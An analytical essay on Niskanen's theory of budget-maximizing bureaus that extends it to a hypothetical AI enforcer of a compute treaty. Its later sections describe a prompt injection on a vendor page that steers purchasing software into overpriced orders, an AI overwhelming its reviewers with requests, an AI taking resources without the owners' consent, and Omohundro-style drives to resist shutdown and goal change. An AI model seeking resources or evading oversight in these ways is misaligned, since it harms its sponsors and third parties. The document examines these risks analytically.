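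The Oregon evidence shows how much a proposer can gain when the sponsor can only accept or reject a proposal. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because they can write their own alternatives. Miller and Moe considered school referendums probably the most realistic application of Niskanen's model, because a large electorate is fairly passive. They pointed out that in a legislature the committee, rather than the bureau, presents the yes-or-no choice. A two-member treaty council could amend a budget proposal much as a committee can, but it would still be vulnerable if all inspections stopped whenever the two members disagreed.

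### What the budget data show

The economist Thomas McGuire realized that Niskanen's model implies a price elasticity of at least one, meaning that a 1 percent rise in price reduces the quantity purchased by at least 1 percent. A budget-maximizing bureau never expands past the point where more output would shrink its budget. The elasticity is exactly one at that point, and above one if costs stop the bureau earlier. In Niskanen's example, 200 inspections are worth 20,000 to the sponsor and 250 are worth only 18,750, so a bureau that carried out 250 could get a larger budget by doing fewer. The elasticity at 250 would be below one.

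In a 1981 survey, McGuire found 19 estimates of this elasticity in three studies, and only 6 were above one. Conybeare, who reports these figures, concluded that the evidence offers little support for budget maximization. Niskanen thought the evidence was mixed but generally favorable. They also disagreed about a 1972 study of state and local services by Thomas Borcherding and Robert Deacon. Conybeare counted it against the model, except for its results on local education and on health and hospitals, while Niskanen said the estimates for most services fit his prediction.

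The model fits only six of the 19 cases and rules out the other 13, which is a poor result. McGuire suggested that this reflects the choice of cases, since most of the studies covered local governments, whose sponsors may be better informed and more powerful than those of federal bureaus. That might explain why a bureau gets less than it wants, but Conybeare pointed out that it does not explain why a sponsor would push output beyond the level that maximizes the budget. He suggested instead that a bargaining sponsor may face a bureau that is too small. In the high-demand example with a flat price, the official would stop at 200 inspections, and a sponsor that pushed for 260 would move the bureau into the range where elasticity is below one.

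High elasticities would not have proved the model right either. If voters themselves cut back sharply when a service becomes more expensive, spending will follow the predicted pattern even if the bureau has no power. Niskanen acknowledged that nobody knows how elastic the public's underlying demand is.

Other researchers have asked how much of government's growth the public wanted. In *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, a review of the quantitative studies, Kiewiet (1991) notes that by the 1970s the public sector accounted for more than half of national output in many Western democracies. He cites a 1977 analysis in which Borcherding related government growth to income, wealth and population, and concluded that rising public demand could explain only about half of it. According to Niskanen, the best studies comparing places at a single time found that when incomes are 1 percent higher,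 demand for most state and local services is less than 1 percent higher. Yet spending on those services grew faster than incomes over the years, which also suggests that demand does not explain all of the growth.

Niskanen preferred to explain the gap by a combination of politics and bureaucracy. But Borcherding's unexplained half includes the effects of everything his variables left out, and it could have other causes that don't require an official who wants a bigger budget. Conybeare discusses William Baumol's argument that government costs will keep rising if productivity grows more slowly in public services than in private industry, because public employers have to match private wages. He also cites Sam Peltzman's view that government grew because voters wanted to redistribute income.

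Some studies tested the effect of a bureau's monopoly more directly. In a test published in 1975, Niskanen found that some merged bureaus received larger budgets than they would have separately. Deacon found in 1979 that local governments in Los Angeles that bought services from outside had lower budgets than those that produced their own. Both results suggest that a sponsor pays more when it has no alternative to a bureau, as Niskanen had argued. They don't show who decided to do without alternatives. It may have been the sponsor, since a legislature usually has to approve a merger.

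### What Niskanen conceded

By his reassessment in the 1990s, Niskanen no longer defended the assumption that the sponsor is passive. He had worked as a budget official and knew that reviewers seek out information, bargain hard and nearly always change what the bureau proposed. He also admitted he should have known better than to assume that bargaining starts from a budget of zero. In Congress, the fallback was often the previous year's appropriation, and a fallback above zero means less overspending than his original model predicted.

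Niskanen did not accept that an active committee would bargain on behalf of the whole legislature, as Miller and Moe's representative committee does. A legislator who uncovers waste gets only a small share of the savings, which are spread over everyone. The legislator can gain much more by threatening the bureau with closer scrutiny unless it puts jobs and contracts where they are politically useful. In Niskanen's revised account, the bureau gives up part of its surplus this way and spends the rest as it likes. Neither side has much reason to shrink the budget. A member of a treaty council might likewise approve more compute for an AI enforcer because its own companies would supply the chips.

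This arrangement gave Niskanen a new explanation for why legislatures use bureaus. He had once thought they did so because contracts with private suppliers were too hard to write and monitor, but he came to see that bureaus are no easier to deal with. He now thought the likelier reason was that a bureau creates a surplus that politicians can share. He agreed with the Congress scholars Morris Fiorina, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast that most of the problems people blame on bureaus ultimately come from how legislatures are organized and make decisions. He compared asking whether the bureau or the legislature was more responsible to asking which blade of a pair of scissors does the cutting.

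He still believed that the waste was large. In the United States during the 1980s, he noted, real defense spending rose by 60 percent without a significant improvement in readiness, and real spending per pupil rose by 40 percent without better graduation rates or achievement. But such figures cannot show whose interests the extra money served. A military base kept open to please a senator and an overstaffed headquarters both appear as higher spending without better results.

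Niskanen suggested a rough way to tell whether the bureau or its sponsor is responsible for waste. If waste has been obvious for years and no politician has objected, it probably serves some political purpose, while waste that nobody has discovered is more likely to be the bureau's fault. This does not help measure the bureau's share, because nobody can count undiscovered waste. He admitted that he did not know how to frame a testable hypothesis about how much of the total to attribute to each.

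## Do officials want bigger budgets?

Niskanen's model assumed a passive sponsor and a bureau head who wants the largest possible budget. Salary is the easiest to check of the rewards Niskanen expected to rise with the budget, because governments keep detailed pay records.

### Do people in growing agencies earn more?

Many economists took for granted that officials earn more when their organization grows. Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that government employees have a particularly strong reason to vote, since their incomes depend on who wins. Later writers added that these employees would vote for candidates who promised to expand the government. In large private firms, salaries do tend to rise faster when the organization grows.

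Johnson and Libecap (1989), in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, found no such pattern among federal white-collar staff. They described the test more fully in a later book chapter, *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* (1994). Their sample was 15,000 employees on the General Schedule, the national pay scale for most federal office workers, with data from 1980 and 1985. They estimated how much pay had changed in each of 45 agencies, allowing for differences between the employees, and compared this with the growth of each agency's workforce. Of the many tests they ran, only one showed a significant positive effect. On that estimate, an agency would have to double in size to raise its salaries by 4.4 percent relative to an agency that didn't grow. This effect was not statistically significant when they left out the Department of Defense.

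Civil service rules explain much of the result. Federal promotions depend so heavily on seniority that qualified people often advance whether their agency grows or shrinks, and raises within a grade are practically automatic. When a growing agency creates senior posts, it can fill them from outside. Congress usually raises pay by the same percentage across the pay schedule, so a thriving agency cannot reward its staff with a bigger raise.

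Growth of the government as a whole didn't bring federal employees bigger raises either. Johnson and Libecap found no significant link between the yearly raises that Congress granted from 1949 to 1990 and the growth of the General Schedule workforce. Over the same period, state and local employment grew by 292 percent and federal employment by only 63 percent, yet federal workers kept earning about 30 percent more on average than state and local workers. Federal employees also didn't vote as if their incomes were at stake. In the 1984 and 1986 elections, they were no more likely to vote than comparable private-sector workers, while state and local employees were more likely to.

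Federal employees raised their pay through their unions, which lobbied for favorable pay laws, and through supervisors, who moved jobs into higher grades than the work justified. Johnson and Libecap estimate that this "grade inflation" added 3 percent to a typical salary between 1980 and 1985, beyond what Congress had authorized. An employee could therefore gain when an agency spent more on the same work.

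Niskanen's model concerns the head of a bureau, but most people in the pay studies never proposed a budget. An agency's growth might still earn its head a better reputation or a better next job. The studies rule out salary as a general reason for staff to want growth, but they do not test power or patronage as motives.

Niskanen nevertheless accepted it as one reason to abandon his assumption. He also came to suspect that his years as a defense analyst might have misled him. Military officers can win promotion only within their own service, so they have an unusually strong interest in its growth, while many civilian officials can move to another bureau. Johnson and Libecap's only positive result depended on the Department of Defense, which fits this suspicion, although their sample covered the department's civilian employees, not its officers.

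### What do officials say they want?

Researchers can also test the motive by asking officials about spending. In *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?*, Dolan (2002) used research from 1996 and 1997 to compare the public's views on 15 spending programs with those of the Senior Executive Service, the top career managers of the US government. According to a report in Government Executive, a magazine for federal managers, the executives favored less spending than the public on 13 of the programs, all but the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security, 47 percent of the public wanted to spend more, but fewer than 10 percent of the executives did.

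The executives did not make an exception for their own departments. Those at Health and Human Services favored less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all part of their department's work. They thought public schools, which were outside that work, deserved an increase more than these programs did. Dolan reasoned that self-serving budget maximizers would have treated their own programs much more generously than other departments' programs.

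The public's answers may explain part of the gap. Dolan acknowledged that Americans tell pollsters the government wastes money but also ask for more spending on particular programs. The executives also knew more about current spending and what was politically possible. For instance, many people greatly overestimate how much the country spends on foreign aid, which may be why the executives were more generous on that question. A comparison with the public therefore cannot show how much money officials want. The Social Security figure is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the public thinks. More than nine in ten executives did not want an increase.

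Surveys of American state governments come closer to Niskanen's subject because agency heads answer questions about their own agencies. The American State Administrators Project has run these surveys since 1964. Wright and Hebert reported on the 1978 round for a federal advisory commission. Almost 1,400 agency heads across all 50 states replied, 42 percent of those contacted. They were asked whether the state as a whole should expand its services, programs and spending, and whether their own agency should.

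| Year | Wanted no expansion of own agency | Wanted own agency to expand by 15% or more | Wanted no expansion of state government overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 25% | 31% | 33% |
| 1974 | 15% | Almost half | 21% |
| 1978 | 21% | Just under a third | 53% |

In every year shown, at least 70 percent of agency heads wanted growth for their own agency. But Niskanen's official wants the largest budget obtainable, and so should pick the largest increase on the form. In 1964, only 31 percent did. Another 41 percent chose a smaller increase, and a quarter wanted none. Some who chose modest figures may have been realistic. State revenue was growing by about 12 percent a year then, so if they were thinking of a single year, a head who wanted 5 percent more was content with a shrinking share of the total.

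The 1978 answers are the most favorable to Niskanen. That June, Californians voted for Proposition 13, which cut property taxes, and much of the country seemed to be in the same mood. The share of agency heads who opposed any growth in state government rose from 21 to 53 percent, but the share who opposed growth in their own agency rose only from 15 to 21 percent. Wright and Hebert compared them to politicians who want to cut spending everywhere except at home. Self-interest would explain the difference, but so would knowledge, because the head of a health department sees the patients it turns away and doesn't see the roads that another department leaves unrepaired.

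Agency heads' views also differed according to the work their agencies did. Nearly 80 percent of those who ran staff agencies, the offices that support the rest of the government, thought the state should hold back its programs and spending. Heads of criminal justice and human services agencies were much keener on expansion.

Bowling, Cho and Wright (2004), in *Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats*, combined eight of these surveys, from 1964 to 1998, and sorted the agency heads into four types. "Aggrandizers" wanted both their agency and the state government to grow, "abiders" wanted neither to grow, "advocates" wanted growth only for their own agency, and "altruists" wanted it only for the rest of the state government. *Successful Resource Seeking Strategies* (McCaskill, Kiel and colleagues, 2018) used the 1964 shares as the starting point of a computer simulation: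 about 62 percent aggrandizers, 20 percent abiders, 12 percent advocates and 6 percent altruists. The paper adds that aggrandizers were still a majority in 1998, at 56 percent, though fewer agency heads in the 1990s wanted very large increases.

Officials who wanted more for their own agencies but not for others, the type Niskanen's theory seems to describe best, were therefore uncommon in 1964. Most of those who wanted their agencies to grow wanted the rest of the government to grow too. They seem to have been motivated more by a belief in public services than by competition for money, although an agency head might also support general growth because it makes a larger share for the agency easier to win.

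Arapis and Bowling (2020), in *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, used about 9,500 responses from eight surveys between 1974 and 2008 to find what distinguished administrators who wanted neither their agency nor the state budget to expand. The administrators' own attitudes mattered, but so did the governor, the groups the agency served, and the state's budget rules and finances. If the wish for a larger budget depends on these things, a sponsor may be able to change it without replacing the official.

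Niskanen suggested that a belief in public service might lead officials to ask for bigger budgets. McCaskill and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Donald Moynihan in which participants who scored high on a measure of public service motivation did not argue for significantly larger budget increases than the others.

### Can a survey reveal what an official would request?

An agency head who ticks "no expansion" on a questionnaire may still ask the governor for 10 percent more. Arapis and Bowling acknowledge that administrators may request more or less than they want, but argue that their strategy starts from that preference.

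Actual budget requests don't reliably show how much money officials want either. An agency head who wants $100 million and expects the legislature to cut every request by a tenth should ask for about $111 million. Another head wants $120 million but asks for $105 million because she expects the governor to reject anything higher. The first requests more even though the second wants more. Requests that rise every year are just as ambiguous, because prices or caseloads may be rising too.

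Political scientists who study budgets have long noticed both kinds of adjustment. Ryu discusses them under budgetary incrementalism, the theory that each year's budget is a small change from the last. On this view, officials moderate their requests but are still likely to ask for more than they need. This doesn't fit Niskanen's original model, in which the official demands everything the sponsor would pay. It would make equal sense for a budget maximizer who faces an active sponsor and fears that an outrageous request will provoke an inquiry, or for an official who wants only a little more than last year.

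In *Budget Requests and Agency Head Selection Methods*, Clarke examined the requests of more than 500 agencies in thirteen American states. The study measured whether governors supported each request and whether they supported an increase over the previous year's budget. The two can differ because an agency that asks for very little may get all of it and still not grow. Elected agency heads from the governor's party received more support on both measures, but those from the opposing party did not. Two officials who want equally large budgets could therefore have good reason to make different requests, depending on who the governor is. To tell how far tactics shaped a request, a researcher would have to learn from the same official both how much money he wanted and how much he asked for.

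Another objection is that officials may be content because they already have plenty. In Niskanen's theory, bureaus are too large, so the officials surveyed might have inherited budgets that their predecessors had already expanded. Dolan's executives, who knew how much their programs received, may have been in this position.

If this objection is right, bureaus may still be too large, but Niskanen's claim about officials' motive is wrong. His official always wants a bigger budget, and would expand the bureau again if the sponsor became more generous. An official who stops wanting more at some level of funding is not maximizing the budget, however high that level is. The surveys found many such officials, unless a large number hid their real wishes from the researchers.

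### What else might an official maximize?

David Friedman proposed that officials maximize their surplus, which is the difference between their budget and the lowest cost of the work they have agreed to do. He thought Niskanen had been wrong to use the total budget. He imagined two bureaucrats. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for himself, a secretary and the rent. Bernie has a budget of $1 million and no duties. Friedman expected most people to prefer Bernie's job.

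Friedman wondered whether anyone had suggested this before. The economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger did so in 1974, three years after Niskanen's book appeared. They called the surplus the discretionary budget, because the bureau can choose to spend it on things like extra staff, better equipment or pleasant offices. According to Niskanen, this brings the theory of bureaus closer to the theory of firms, since the discretionary budget is the nearest thing a bureau has to profit.

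The change makes a large difference to the earlier example, in which a sponsor buys inspections from a bureau. With a = 200, b = 1, c = 75 and d = 0.25 as before, and a sponsor that makes no counteroffer, the discretionary budget is

B − TC = (a − c)Q − (b/2 + d)Q²

An extra inspection adds to this sum as long as the sponsor values it at more than it costs. The official therefore stops at 83.3 inspections, the output that Miller and Moe considered socially optimal. The sponsor would pay 13,194 for these inspections, which could be done for 7,986, leaving the official 5,208 to spend freely.

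In a 1975 paper, Niskanen assumed that the official cares about both output and the discretionary budget. Such an official would choose a number of inspections between 83.3 and the original model's 166.7. The middle row below shows one possible compromise.

| What the head of the bureau wants | Inspections | Budget | Minimum cost | Discretionary budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest discretionary budget | 83.3 | 13,194 | 7,986 | 5,208 |
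| Some of each | 125 | 17,188 | 13,281 | 3,906 |
| The largest total budget | 166.7 | 19,444 | 19,444 | 0 |

The budget maximizer carries out too many inspections, but does so cheaply. A head who wants the largest discretionary budget instead carries out fewer inspections than a competitive industry would and spends nearly 40 percent of the budget on something else, so an auditor would find many problems.

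An official who wants discretionary money also always benefits from lower costs, as long as the sponsor doesn't find out about them. If the cost of the first inspection falls from 75 to 50, the bureau can expand to 100 inspections, and its discretionary budget grows from 5,208 to 7,500.

Niskanen was uneasy about his original assumption even while he was writing the book. It implied that bureaus waste money only when the sponsor has no use for more output, but he saw waste nearly everywhere he worked. The revised theory, in which officials want discretionary money, implies that waste is normal. His observations support it only modestly, since he adopted it partly because it fitted what he had already seen. The theory also predicts spending like the grade inflation that Johnson and Libecap measured, but that spending may not have been waste. The Congressional Budget Office thought supervisors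 were making up for federal pay that had fallen behind the private sector, and bureaus need to keep their staff to do their work.

The surveys are much weaker evidence against the claim that officials maximize their discretionary budget than against the claim that they maximize their total budget. The state surveys asked about "services, programs and expenditures" together, so an agency head who wanted more money without more work had no way to say so. Social Security is an even clearer case because most of any increase would go straight to pensioners, much as Abe's millions go to the paper supplier. An executive who cared only about discretionary money would have little reason to want it.

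Friedman's example leaves out that suppliers will treat Abe as an important man because he decides who gets a $9.9 million contract. Power and patronage were on Niskanen's original list, and they may depend on the total budget even if comfort depends on the surplus. Some people would take Abe's job for the power and patronage, and others because they think tax forms matter.

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy objected to both versions. In *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985) and a later book, he kept the assumption that officials are self-interested but denied that a larger budget is usually in their interest. Everyone in the bureau shares the benefits of a larger budget, whether or not they helped to win it, so each official does better to pursue personal advantages instead. Senior officials have the most influence over the budget, and Dunleavy thought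 they would rather do interesting work in a small, elite office close to political power than manage a large staff and the trouble that comes with it. He argued that they therefore try to reshape the bureau to suit these preferences, which he called bureau-shaping. They may happily hand routine work to contractors or separate agencies, even if they might lose most of their budget by doing so. This could explain why many British officials went along with reforms in the 1980s that moved much of their departments' work into new agencies.

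### Niskanen's own verdict

In his reassessment, Niskanen concluded that economists should completely drop the assumption that officials maximize their total budget and assume instead that they maximize their discretionary budget. He kept the rest of his approach, including its focus on incentives. He still believed that bureaus cost too much but no longer thought they always produce too much.

The old model still described one kind of official. Downs had distinguished several types, including "climbers", who want power and prestige for themselves, "conservers", who want to keep what they have, and "zealots", who pursue a narrow policy almost single-mindedly. Niskanen used "zealot" for an official who cares about the bureau's output for its own sake. This official has no use for spare staff or a pleasant office and would rather spend the money on more inspections. The zealot in the example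 therefore carries out all 166.7 inspections as cheaply as possible, as the budget maximizer does.

The zealot and the budget maximizer behave differently only when the sponsor values the service very highly. In the earlier case with a = 400, the budget maximizer stopped at 400 inspections and wasted the remaining 10,000. A zealot would spend that money on more than 30 further inspections that the sponsor doesn't want. This is why Niskanen could say that the zealot maximizes output, and that we can explain what the zealot does without assuming a love of budgets.

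A survey cannot easily distinguish zealots from climbers, because both would say that their agency should grow. *The Policy Preferences of Senior Civil Servants* (Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gives some idea of how rare single-minded officials may be. Nearly 1,000 senior officials in Pakistan chose their two most important priorities from a list of nine, such as education, health, and law and order. They then divided an imaginary budget between the two several times, while the researchers changed how much each priority cost to fund.

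Police officials tended to choose law and order, their own field, as a priority. But 81 percent of the officials treated their two priorities as complements, trying to keep both reasonably well funded even when one had become expensive. Only 10 percent gave either priority more than 72 percent of the weight in their decisions, and only 1 percent gave one more than 82 percent. These results suggest that most of the officials would not pursue one priority to the exclusion of the other. The experiment does not show whether they wanted larger budgets, because the money was hypothetical and its total was fixed.

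Niskanen thought that zealots usually lose. A zealot who spends spare money on inspections deprives colleagues who want more staff and politicians who want the bureau to spend it in their districts. In his explanation, zealots lose only because so many people around them want the money for something else. He had spent a long career as what he called a zealot for efficiency, and had concluded that nobody could make government much more efficient without changing the institutions around it.

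## Which assumptions of the model still hold when an AI does the enforcing?

Niskanen explained overspending by the incentives a bureau creates, not by the character of its officials. In his reassessment, he accepted that officials may well have distinctive characters, since people choose employers whose rewards suit them, but he thought the theory didn't depend on this. If he was right, much of the theory should still hold when an AI takes over the work, as long as the AI is in the same position as the officials.

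Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates work to an agent whose actions the principal cannot fully see or control. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that the theory was developed around human agents, and that the usual ways of controlling an agent may be harder to apply to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) examined six standard assumptions of the theory and concluded that each applies to AI in public administration, though some only in an altered form. The results for Niskanen's own assumptions are more mixed.

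| Niskanen's assumption | Does it hold for an AI enforcer? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The head of the bureau gains from a larger budget | Not through pay or perquisites | Training that instils a similar aim |
| The bureau is the only supplier | Probably | A second AI system, and staff who can switch to it |
| The bureau knows its costs better than the sponsor | Yes, at first | Usage logs and trials on copies of the AI |
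| The sponsor pays a lump sum for a whole program | Depends on the contract | A reliable way to count output |
| The sponsor accepts or rejects without bargaining | Depends on the workload | Fewer requests, or limits agreed in advance |

### What an AI could gain from a larger budget

An AI receives no salary and gains nothing from a pleasant office. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so it lacks the usual motives for departing from the principal's wishes, such as a taste for leisure, perquisites or empire-building. Its decisions can still differ from what the principal would choose. Nobody can write down everything a principal wants, so a system told to resolve customers' tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The system may also act on information that the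 principal never sees. In one of their examples, a manufacturer's purchasing software reads a vendor's catalogue page containing an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The software then places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review. The manufacturer can see the orders but not the reasoning behind them. Wuttke and colleagues describe such divergence as "technically induced rather than motivational".

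Training could give an AI a taste for resources. Suppose a developer rewards an enforcer for finding breaches, and it finds the most during training when it has the most compute. It might learn to ask for compute even when more would not help. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, forbids them to pursue additional goals such as accumulating compute, data or credentials. The rule suggests that OpenAI takes the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show that the models comply. It also allows a model to consider such things when they are strictly instrumental to following its instructions, and an enforcer told to find every illegal training run could justify a great deal of compute on those grounds.

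Because an AI has no salary, Niskanen's proposed bonus for officials who do the same work on a smaller budget is also unavailable. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, incentive pay does not influence an AI, which leaves monitoring it and building limits into it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) nevertheless recommends incentive schemes for AI agents, alongside restrictions on what they can bring about. The two positions are closer than they look, because a developer can penalize a model during training for the compute it uses, which would work much like Niskanen's bonus. However, the developer would have to apply the penalty, and the sponsor might have no say in it.

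### Whether the sponsor has an alternative

A treaty would probably create only one enforcement body. But its sponsor could recreate some of the competition between bureaus that Niskanen favored by running a second AI, from another company, on the same sensor readings. This would cost much less than a second inspectorate, but it would achieve little if both systems were copies of the same model or if one company rented compute to both.

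The alternative may also disappear over time. In standard principal-agent theory, the principal can dictate the terms of the contract. But Wuttke and colleagues point out that governments often have to work within outside vendors' constraints and cannot easily take the work back once AI has replaced their own experts. A treaty council that dismissed its human inspectors would have little to bargain with if the supplier later raised its prices.

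An AI could make a monopoly more wasteful even if its motives were no worse than an official's. In Niskanen's model, waste is greatest when unit costs are flat. If every inspection in the example cost 100, the bureau's output would rise from 166.7 to 200. Niskanen inferred that bureaus may have some incentive to choose methods expensive on a small scale and cheap on a large one. An enforcer that rents compute by the hour has nearly flat unit costs, while a growing human inspectorate has to compete for scarce engineers, which raises its unit costs.

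### How well the sponsor can know the costs

The people who run an AI enforcer would at first know much better than the council how much compute a year of checking requires. But the council could learn more than Niskanen's legislature. To verify a slowdown in AI research, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies log all their computing work by type and by GPU-hours, the hours each processor runs. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even against significant efforts to cheat. In the example with a = 400, the bureau wasted 10,000 of its 80,000, or 12.5 percent. With a log that accurate, an auditor who could tell useful computing from padding might detect waste on this scale.

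A log shows what the enforcer has used, but not what a smaller program would have cost, which is the information Niskanen's official hides. The council can test this directly with software by giving a copy of the AI last year's sensor readings and half the compute, then counting how many known breaches the copy misses. A few such trials would reveal much of the cost schedule. Nobody can run the same trials on a human inspectorate, and this is probably the largest difference between an AI and a bureau.

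*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that the agent would keep an advantage even if the principal could observe its internal states, because those states would not reliably reveal its intent. The council can count missed breaches without knowing the AI's intent. But intent would matter if the AI deliberately missed more breaches when it had little compute, because the trials would then make a small program look worse than it is, as Niskanen's official did.

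### How the sponsor pays and how closely it looks

In the treaty draft described earlier, the council adopts a budget for the whole body, which is close to Niskanen's lump sum. The council could instead pay for some of the work by the unit, since compute has an hourly price and software can count the sites it has checked. But the council wants to prevent illegal training runs, and it cannot count runs that never happened. Paying for each reported breach would reward false alarms, and paying for each site checked would reward careless checks.

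The council could also agree on limits before the work begins. The 2025 *Model Spec* requires a shared "scope of autonomy", which covers the sub-goals a model may pursue and the side effects its user will accept, including money spent and data or access required. Under such limits, an enforcer would have to justify its compute and its cameras separately instead of offering a year's program as a package. The limits would protect the council only if the enforcer's operators, who would be its users, could not relax them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the October 2026 revision lets users override a related rule, on controlling side effects, that they could not override before.

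Niskanen gave up the assumption of a passive sponsor, but an AI could make it hold again by submitting more requests than anyone can read. Darapaneni and colleagues model how many of an AI's actions to review when reviews are costly and errors spread through unreviewed actions. In one case with illustrative parameters, the expected harm from an unreviewed action is 80 percent of the cost of reviewing it, and the best policy is to review about 92 percent of the actions. A council that meets a few times a year could not review that share of thousands of access requests a day, so it would have to delegate the reviews or let most requests through.

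### What happens without a taste for budgets

An enforcer that has no interest in money and values only inspections, without limit, resembles Niskanen's zealot. The table applies to this kind of enforcer both Niskanen's formulas and Miller and Moe's version in which the sponsor reveals its demand and pays a flat price, with b = 1, c = 75 and d = 0.25 as before. The figures for an enforcer that seeks the most inspections or a fixed number of them are original calculations, not published results.

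| What the enforcer seeks | How the sponsor pays | Inspections, a = 200 | Budget, a = 200 | Inspections, a = 400 | Budget, a = 400 | Sponsor's surplus, a = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest budget | All-or-nothing | 166.7 | 19,444 | 400 | 80,000 | 0 |
| The most inspections | All-or-nothing | 166.7 | 19,444 | 433.3 | 79,444 | 0 |
| The largest budget | Flat price | 100 | 10,000 | 200 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
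| The most inspections | Flat price | 100 | 10,000 | 260 | 36,400 | 33,800 |
| Exactly 100 inspections | Actual cost | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 25,000 |

An output maximizer that makes an all-or-nothing offer expands until its costs use up the whole budget. At a = 200, it asks for the same budget as the budget maximizer. At a = 400, it accepts 556 less and carries out 33 more inspections. The last inspection costs 292 and has a value of minus 33, so the sponsor would pay to avoid it. The sponsor still gets no surplus, even though an auditor would find no waste.

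An enforcer told to supply exactly 100 inspections needs a budget of 10,000 in both cases. Its request does not rise when the sponsor becomes more worried about illegal training and is willing to pay more. But the sponsor has to choose the right number. At a = 400, a competitive industry would carry out 260 inspections, so a target of 100 is much too low. Even with that target, the sponsor keeps a surplus of 25,000, while either maximizer would leave it no surplus by making an all-or-nothing offer.

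The fixed target saves money only if the sponsor pays what the work costs. A sponsor that knew nothing about costs would pay up to 15,000 for the same 100 inspections at a = 200, and up to 35,000 at a = 400. An operator who wanted a surplus could ask for the full amount, even if the AI's target stayed at 100 inspections.

Motive makes a larger difference when the sponsor pays a flat price. At a = 400, the budget maximizer wastes 15,000 of the 40,000 it receives. The output maximizer sets a price of 140 instead of 200, because the lower price lets it carry out more inspections, and it produces the competitive output without waste. A selfless enforcer is therefore a very good supplier if the sponsor bargains, but no better than a selfish one if the sponsor doesn't.

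When the enforcer makes an all-or-nothing offer, its budget changes by less than 1 percent if it maximizes output instead of its budget. Replacing the offer with a flat price, or the objective with a fixed target, cuts the budget by about half or more. Niskanen's result therefore depends much less on self-interest than on whether the enforcer's objective has a limit and whether the sponsor knows enough about costs, or bargains well enough, to refuse the offer.

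### Can the sponsor change what the enforcer wants?

A legislature can replace an official but cannot change what the official wants, whereas a developer can try to change what an AI wants. If the council could change the enforcer's objective from "as many inspections as possible" to "100 inspections", the budget in the low-demand example would fall from 19,444 to 10,000. This would be an exception to Niskanen's conclusion that large gains in efficiency require changing the institutions around a bureau.

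Developers sometimes revise the aims they set for their models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganizes the company's guidance around five values, and Mowshowitz reports that a new section requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. Changing the guidance is easier than making a trained model follow it. The developer also controls the guidance, so a council that wanted to set its enforcer's objective would have to secure that right in the contract.

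An AI may also have no stable objective to change. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that economists' picture of an agent maximizing something often fits AI agents better than people, because developers train and deploy them to optimize objective functions. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes some supporting evidence from a study by Seror, in which about forty leading models made choices in moral dilemmas with prices attached to the options. At least one model from each major provider behaved as if it were maximizing a fairly stable set of moral preferences. Many of the other models may not have, and consistent answers to moral dilemmas do not show that a model would make consistent budget requests. An enforcer without a stable objective might ask for 5 percent more compute under one wording of its instructions and 30 percent more under another. Niskanen's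 formulas could not predict its requests, which would depend more on whoever wrote the instructions than on any aim of the AI's own.

The analogy also assumes that the enforcer can spend only what the sponsor provides. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* quotes a warning by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that "a law enforcement system may abruptly start seizing resources", and objects that this fear does not fit what economists have learned about agents who fail their principals. But an AI with access to other people's chips might not have to persuade the sponsor to pay, as Niskanen's official does. If the output maximizer in the low-demand example obtained a fifth of its resources without paying, it would carry out 200 inspections instead of 166.7. These would cost 25,000. The sponsor would pay 20,000, and the owners of the chips would bear the other 5,000 without having agreed to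 it.

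## Would an AI enforcer's own reasoning lead it to seek more resources?

An enforcer with no interest in money can still ask for nearly as much of it as Niskanen's official if it values inspections without limit. Some researchers argue more broadly that almost any capable agent will seek resources, whatever its objective, because resources help with nearly everything. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for this in 2008, and in 2012 Bostrom stated it as the thesis of instrumental convergence. The thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same instrumental goals useful, where an instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another. If this applies to an AI enforcer, its own reasoning could lead it to demand resources even if nobody around it gained from a larger budget.

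### Why almost any goal might call for resources

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, restated the argument with a robot whose only aim is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power, and with more money it could buy chess books and hire tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get these resources. It also has reason to stop people from unplugging it, since it would then win no games, and to resist anyone who tries to make it value checkers as well. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects a system to act on them "unless something explicitly contradicts them".

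An enforcer told to catch as many illegal training runs as possible would be in much the same position. Better sensors would give it more readings, and more compute would let it analyze them. Omohundro adds that such a system should divide its resources so that an extra unit would do equal good wherever it went. If another $1 million of cameras would catch two more runs a year and another $1 million of compute would catch five, the enforcer should ask for compute. Once it has enough compute to analyze every reading, cameras become the bottleneck, and it should ask for those next.

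Bostrom's version assumes little about what the agent wants. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. But whatever its goal, an agent would usually be more likely to achieve it if it survived, kept the same goal, improved its thinking, and had better technology and more resources. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these things.

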